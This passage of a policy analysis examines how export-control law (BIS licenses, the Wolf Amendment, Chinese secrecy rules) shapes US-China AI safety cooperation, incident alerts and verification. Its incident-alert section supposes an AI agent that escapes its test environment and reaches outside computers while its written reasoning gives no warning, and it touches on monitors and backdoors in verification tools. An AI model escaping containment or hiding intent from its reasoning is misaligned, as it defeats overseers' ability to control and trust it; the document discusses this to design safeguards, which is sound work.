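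BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. The Chinese account includes no such agreement, and on the same day Trump spoke against global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Without a text of the agreement, the report is too weak to rely on. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the presidents to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them another chance to produce a text.

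### What can change the law

Even if the two governments published a joint promise to share the results of safety tests, the promise would not permit an American company to send a controlled answer key to Beijing. At most, it might give an engineer who relied on it in good faith a defense to a criminal charge.

Four instruments can make a controlled transfer lawful.

1. A license suits a project with known partners.
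2. A general authorization, such as a license exception, suits transfers whose recipients nobody can name in advance. BIS can write one by regulation, and it can put the rule into force before taking public comments, as it did with the chip rule in November 2026.
3. A statute can create a permission, pay for a program or remove a bar that BIS has no power to lift. The Nunn-Lugar law did the first two for nuclear security in Russia.
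4. A treaty can bind the United States internationally, but it may need a further law before it changes anyone's rights at home. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court refused to enforce a treaty obligation that Congress had not written into domestic law, even though the president had told state courts to comply.

For most AI safety work, a license exception is the natural choice. The president controls BIS, so he could promise an exception in a summit statement and have it in force within weeks, but his successor could withdraw it just as quickly. A statute would last longer, but few members of Congress would probably want to vote for sharing AI knowledge with China.

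China needs to take a matching step. Its commerce ministry has offered automatic licenses for some joint research under its draft catalogue (Announcement No. 48). However, the offer was made only in a spokesperson's statement and does not lift the separate rules on data and state secrets.

### The Wolf Amendment

Some prohibitions apply to officials rather than exporters. The best known is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has included in yearly spending laws since 2011. It bars NASA, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and, in later versions, the National Space Council from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or any Chinese-owned company.

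The amendment is much narrower than a general ban on scientific cooperation with China, though people sometimes cite it as one. It does not bind the Treasury, the State Department or the Commerce Department, which houses the American testing institute. Nor does it bind a company or university that uses its own money, though NASA applies it to the research grants it awards. It also covers only bilateral work, so OSTP can join a multilateral meeting that includes China.

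OSTP advises the president on AI, so the bar could still affect who attends a US-China dialogue. The office can use an exception if, after consulting the FBI, it certifies that an activity poses no risk of transferring technology or information with security or economic implications. It must also certify that the activity will not knowingly involve Chinese officials whom the United States has found to be directly involved in human rights violations. Congress must receive the certification 30 days in advance, which is too long for an urgent alert. The "no risk" standard would probably allow a meeting on vocabulary but not a workshop on how to break a model's safeguards.

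Whether the amendment can restrict diplomacy is also disputed. In September 2011 the Justice Department concluded that Congress could not constitutionally use it to stop OSTP from conducting diplomacy for the president. The next month, the Government Accountability Office found that OSTP had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on talks with Chinese officials. No court has settled the question. The simplest solution is for the Treasury or the State Department to lead, as Bessent has done so far.

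### Where rivals could work together

The paper by Bucknall and colleagues, a group of 22 researchers led from Oxford, is the best attempt to sort safety research by its risk to the sharer. For each area of research, they ask whether cooperation could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden weakness in shared software.

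They apply these criteria to four areas:

- *verification*, meaning ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power its training used;
- *protocols*, meaning agreed procedures and definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident;
- *infrastructure*, meaning shared software or computers for safety research;
- *evaluations*, meaning methods for testing what a model can do.

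According to the paper, verification and protocols are less challenging for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know, and verification checks a claim without necessarily uncovering anything new. Shared computers can train any model, and a good evaluation may include techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The paper's example is the instruction to "think step by step", which testers found useful and developers then built into their products.

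The ranking is expert judgment. The researchers did not score past projects or measure how much capability leaked from any of them, and they say they do not aim to identify the most suitable areas definitively. They leave out the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a low-risk topic on their list may have little value. They do not advise against work on infrastructure or evaluations.

Their ranking does not match the areas' legal exposure, because export restrictions depend on the specific control-list entry and recipient, and each area includes both controlled and uncontrolled work.

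| Area | Judgment of Bucknall and colleagues | Usually free to share with an unlisted Chinese partner | Likely to need a US license for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Less challenging | Published methods for checking training data or labeling AI-made images | Know-how for building checks into advanced chips |
| Protocols | Less challenging | Definitions, reporting forms, published standards | Unpublished annexes with weapons-related detail |
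| Infrastructure | More challenging | Open-source test software | Advanced chips, and some large data centers that serve Chinese companies |
| Evaluations | More challenging | Tests for false or biased answers | Pathogen answer keys, some hacking tools |

Whether a shared research cluster exceeds the 12 million threshold in the November 2026 rule can depend on who is allowed to use it. Suppose the partners put 1,000 high-end chips in Singapore, with a total processing performance of about 15.8 million. If Chinese companies could use all of it, the cluster would exceed the threshold. If the operator reserved half of the chips for other users, the Chinese share would be about 7.9 million, below the threshold. The partners would still need to check the ordinary controls on sending the chips to Singapore and ask BIS whether it would count only the Chinese share.

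### An incident alert in three levels

The incident channel is the most concrete part of the September agreement, and an alert is short enough to draft. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, expected the November talks to cover which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and the consequences of failing to report. Export law mainly affects what information to include.

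Suppose that an agent made by the American company escapes from a test. The alert could have three levels of detail.

1. That it happened: "On March 3 an AI agent left its test environment and reached outside computers. The developer stopped it after 40 minutes. We have no sign that anyone intended this. Other developers' agents may have the same weakness."
2. How the developer detected it: "Network logs recorded connections to addresses outside the agent's permitted list. Its written reasoning gave no warning. Developers should check outgoing connections and not rely on the reasoning alone."
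3. How to reproduce it: the web page that set off the behavior, the agent's settings, and the code with which it broke out.

Like a bare test score, the first level is probably not "technology", but it may still serve the channel's most urgent purpose. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports a warning from Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A government can correct that mistake without explaining how the system works.

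The second level contains some know-how, but in this example the know-how is about ordinary network monitoring and would be EAR99. The legal risk would rise if the developer had used a secret monitor to catch the agent and the alert explained how to build one. The alert would still not match any entry on the control list, but it would be technology, so the sender would have to check the recipient and the end use.

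The risk rises sharply at the third level, where the controls on intrusion software may apply. If the agent had been working on a listed pathogen instead, the reproduction steps could contain controlled biological technology.

### The same alert to London and Beijing

| | British AI Security Institute | Chinese institute |
|---|---|---|
| That it happened | No license | Probably no license |
| How the developer detected it | No license while the method is EAR99 | No license if the recipient and its use pass the checks; an Entity List recipient may need one |
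| How to reproduce it | Usually no license if the institute is coordinating the repair; listed attack tools need an exception or a license | No license for know-how if the institute is fixing the same flaw; otherwise probably a license for listed items |

These answers assume that no is-informed letter covers the material and that nothing in it is classified or military.

Which organization serves as the Chinese institute matters more than what it is called. China's nearest counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research bodies founded in 2025. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on the Entity List since March 2025. A company that emails a second-level alert to the whole network may therefore need a license to include the academy.

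The company could avoid much of this by reporting to its own government, which is not an export, and letting officials pass on the alert. The provision for joint programs in License Exception GOV might cover what officials send, apart from chemical and biological details. BIS should confirm in writing, before an emergency, that the incident channel qualifies.

Alerts from Beijing face different obstacles. China's vulnerability rule may stop the university from alerting an American agency directly, but the university could report the flaw to a Chinese ministry, which could then use the channel. If the flaw is in a sensitive Chinese system, secrecy law might keep Beijing from ever sending more than the first level.

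A bare alert is also hard to believe. If Washington says that an intrusion into a Chinese network was an accident, Chinese officials may want to check the claim against the logs and the code, which are the parts that need a license. The sender can partly solve this problem by attaching a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full report. The recipient cannot reconstruct the report from the hash, but if the sender later gets permission to share the report, the recipient can compute the hash again and compare the two. A match proves that the report existed at the time of the alert and has not been altered since, but not that it is true.

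### Checking promises without giving away the chip

An agreement that limits what the parties do, and not only what they tell each other, needs verification. If both countries promised not to train a model above a certain size without safety tests, each would want to know how much computing power the other's data centers had used.

An inspector could count the racks in an American data center without learning much that the EAR control, but the count would not show what the chips have been used for. A device inside or beside each chip that records its work might be a more reliable check, but the engineers designing it may need controlled details of the chip. Bucknall and colleagues also warn that inspectors could learn about a site's security systems, which could help an attacker.

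One suggestion that would also help with the law is to follow the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries photograph one another's territory from aircraft, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. The parties to an AI agreement could likewise agree on the measurements in advance, so that a device reports total computation and nothing about the model. Their lawyers could then classify one known set of outputs before any inspection.

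The other suggestion is to develop the verification tools in public and pay outsiders to find faults. The researchers propose this to stop a partner from hiding a backdoor that would let it cheat, but publication would also take the tools outside the EAR. The chipmaker's unpublished designs would still be subject to the EAR, so the method works best for devices that don't depend on knowing how the chip works inside. China would also have to give permission, since a visit to one of its data centers could involve important data or state secrets.

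### A standing exemption or case-by-case control

The main dispute is whether safety information should have a standing exemption or whether officials should decide each case.

Supporters of an exemption can argue that licensing is too slow, since a flaw in a widely used agent could spread within hours, long before BIS decided an application. Legal uncertainty adds to the delay, because a small laboratory without an export lawyer may not share what it knows even when the law allows it. Defenders of case-by-case control reply that officials can approve named recipients in advance. That works for a regular partner such as the British institute, but not when the flaw is in a product whose maker was not named in advance.

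The worry about leaking capability is more serious. A recipient may learn how to make its own model perform better from an explanation of how testers got a model to perform a dangerous task. Supporters could respond by excluding training methods, weights and performance-raising techniques from the exemption. This would remove most of the danger, but also much of the research a foreign safety team would want.

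A workable exemption would not depend on the sender's stated purpose, which could be false. Like the rule on vulnerability disclosure, it would limit recipients to those repairing a flaw or coordinating its repair. It would also list the permitted contents and require a record that BIS could audit. A dishonest recipient could still claim to be repairing a flaw, so BIS should keep the power to exclude named organizations.

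The two sides distrust each other. American officials may fear that Beijing will read alerts to learn how well American companies detect misbehavior, and send little in return. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, also quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, supports exchanges on incidents and testing methods but says that China would not accept being "folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. A license with American audits and end-use statements looks much like such a framework. A commentator named Chen, quoted by Asia Times, doubts that Washington will compromise on export controls at all. An exemption with the same terms for both sides would answer part of Cai's complaint, whereas case-by-case control would let a government refuse any exchange, and the other side may see a refusal as bad faith.

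*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes keeping export controls off the agenda and limiting the talks to a modest exchange of technical best practices. This is a sensible negotiating tactic, because a demand to relax the chip rules could end the whole dialogue. But export controls cover some best practices, so export lawyers should help prepare the exchange even if nobody negotiates over the controls.

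The better argument is for a narrow exemption that covers the first two levels of an alert, and the third level when the recipient is repairing the flaw. Weights, training methods and weapons-related details should stay under individual review. The exemption would change little at first for most AI knowledge, since much of it is already EAR99, and nobody has shown that export law has stopped an AI incident alert. It would mainly protect alerts if BIS lists more AI methods or sends another letter like the one of June 2026.

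### Terms for an incident agreement

A US-China agreement on these lines could be short. Five terms would do most of the work.

1. The agreement itself authorizes no transfer. Each government will issue the exception or license that its own law requires, and the channel opens for each level of detail only when both have done so.
2. Each side names a contact who can reach technical experts and licensing officials at any hour. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has one institution that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security and diplomacy, so this term may be harder to fulfill than it looks.
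3. A first-level alert goes out within 24 hours and a second-level alert within a week. Reproduction steps follow only if the recipient needs them for a repair and the law of the sending country allows it.
4. Neither government restricts a developer's model solely because the developer reported an incident. Amazon's report on Fable 5 preceded an order that shut down the model worldwide, and other companies will have noticed. Officials would refuse to give up the power to act on a real danger, but they could promise to complete their own technical evaluation first.
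5. Each side tells the other when a change in its law affects what it can send.

An agreement with Britain could drop most of the limits on detail. It should instead deal with the problem the institute met in June 2026. BIS could write a standing exception for the institute's safety testing and state in the rule that a letter to a company does not suspend the exception unless the letter expressly says so. The United States could still cut off the institute, but an official would have to decide to.
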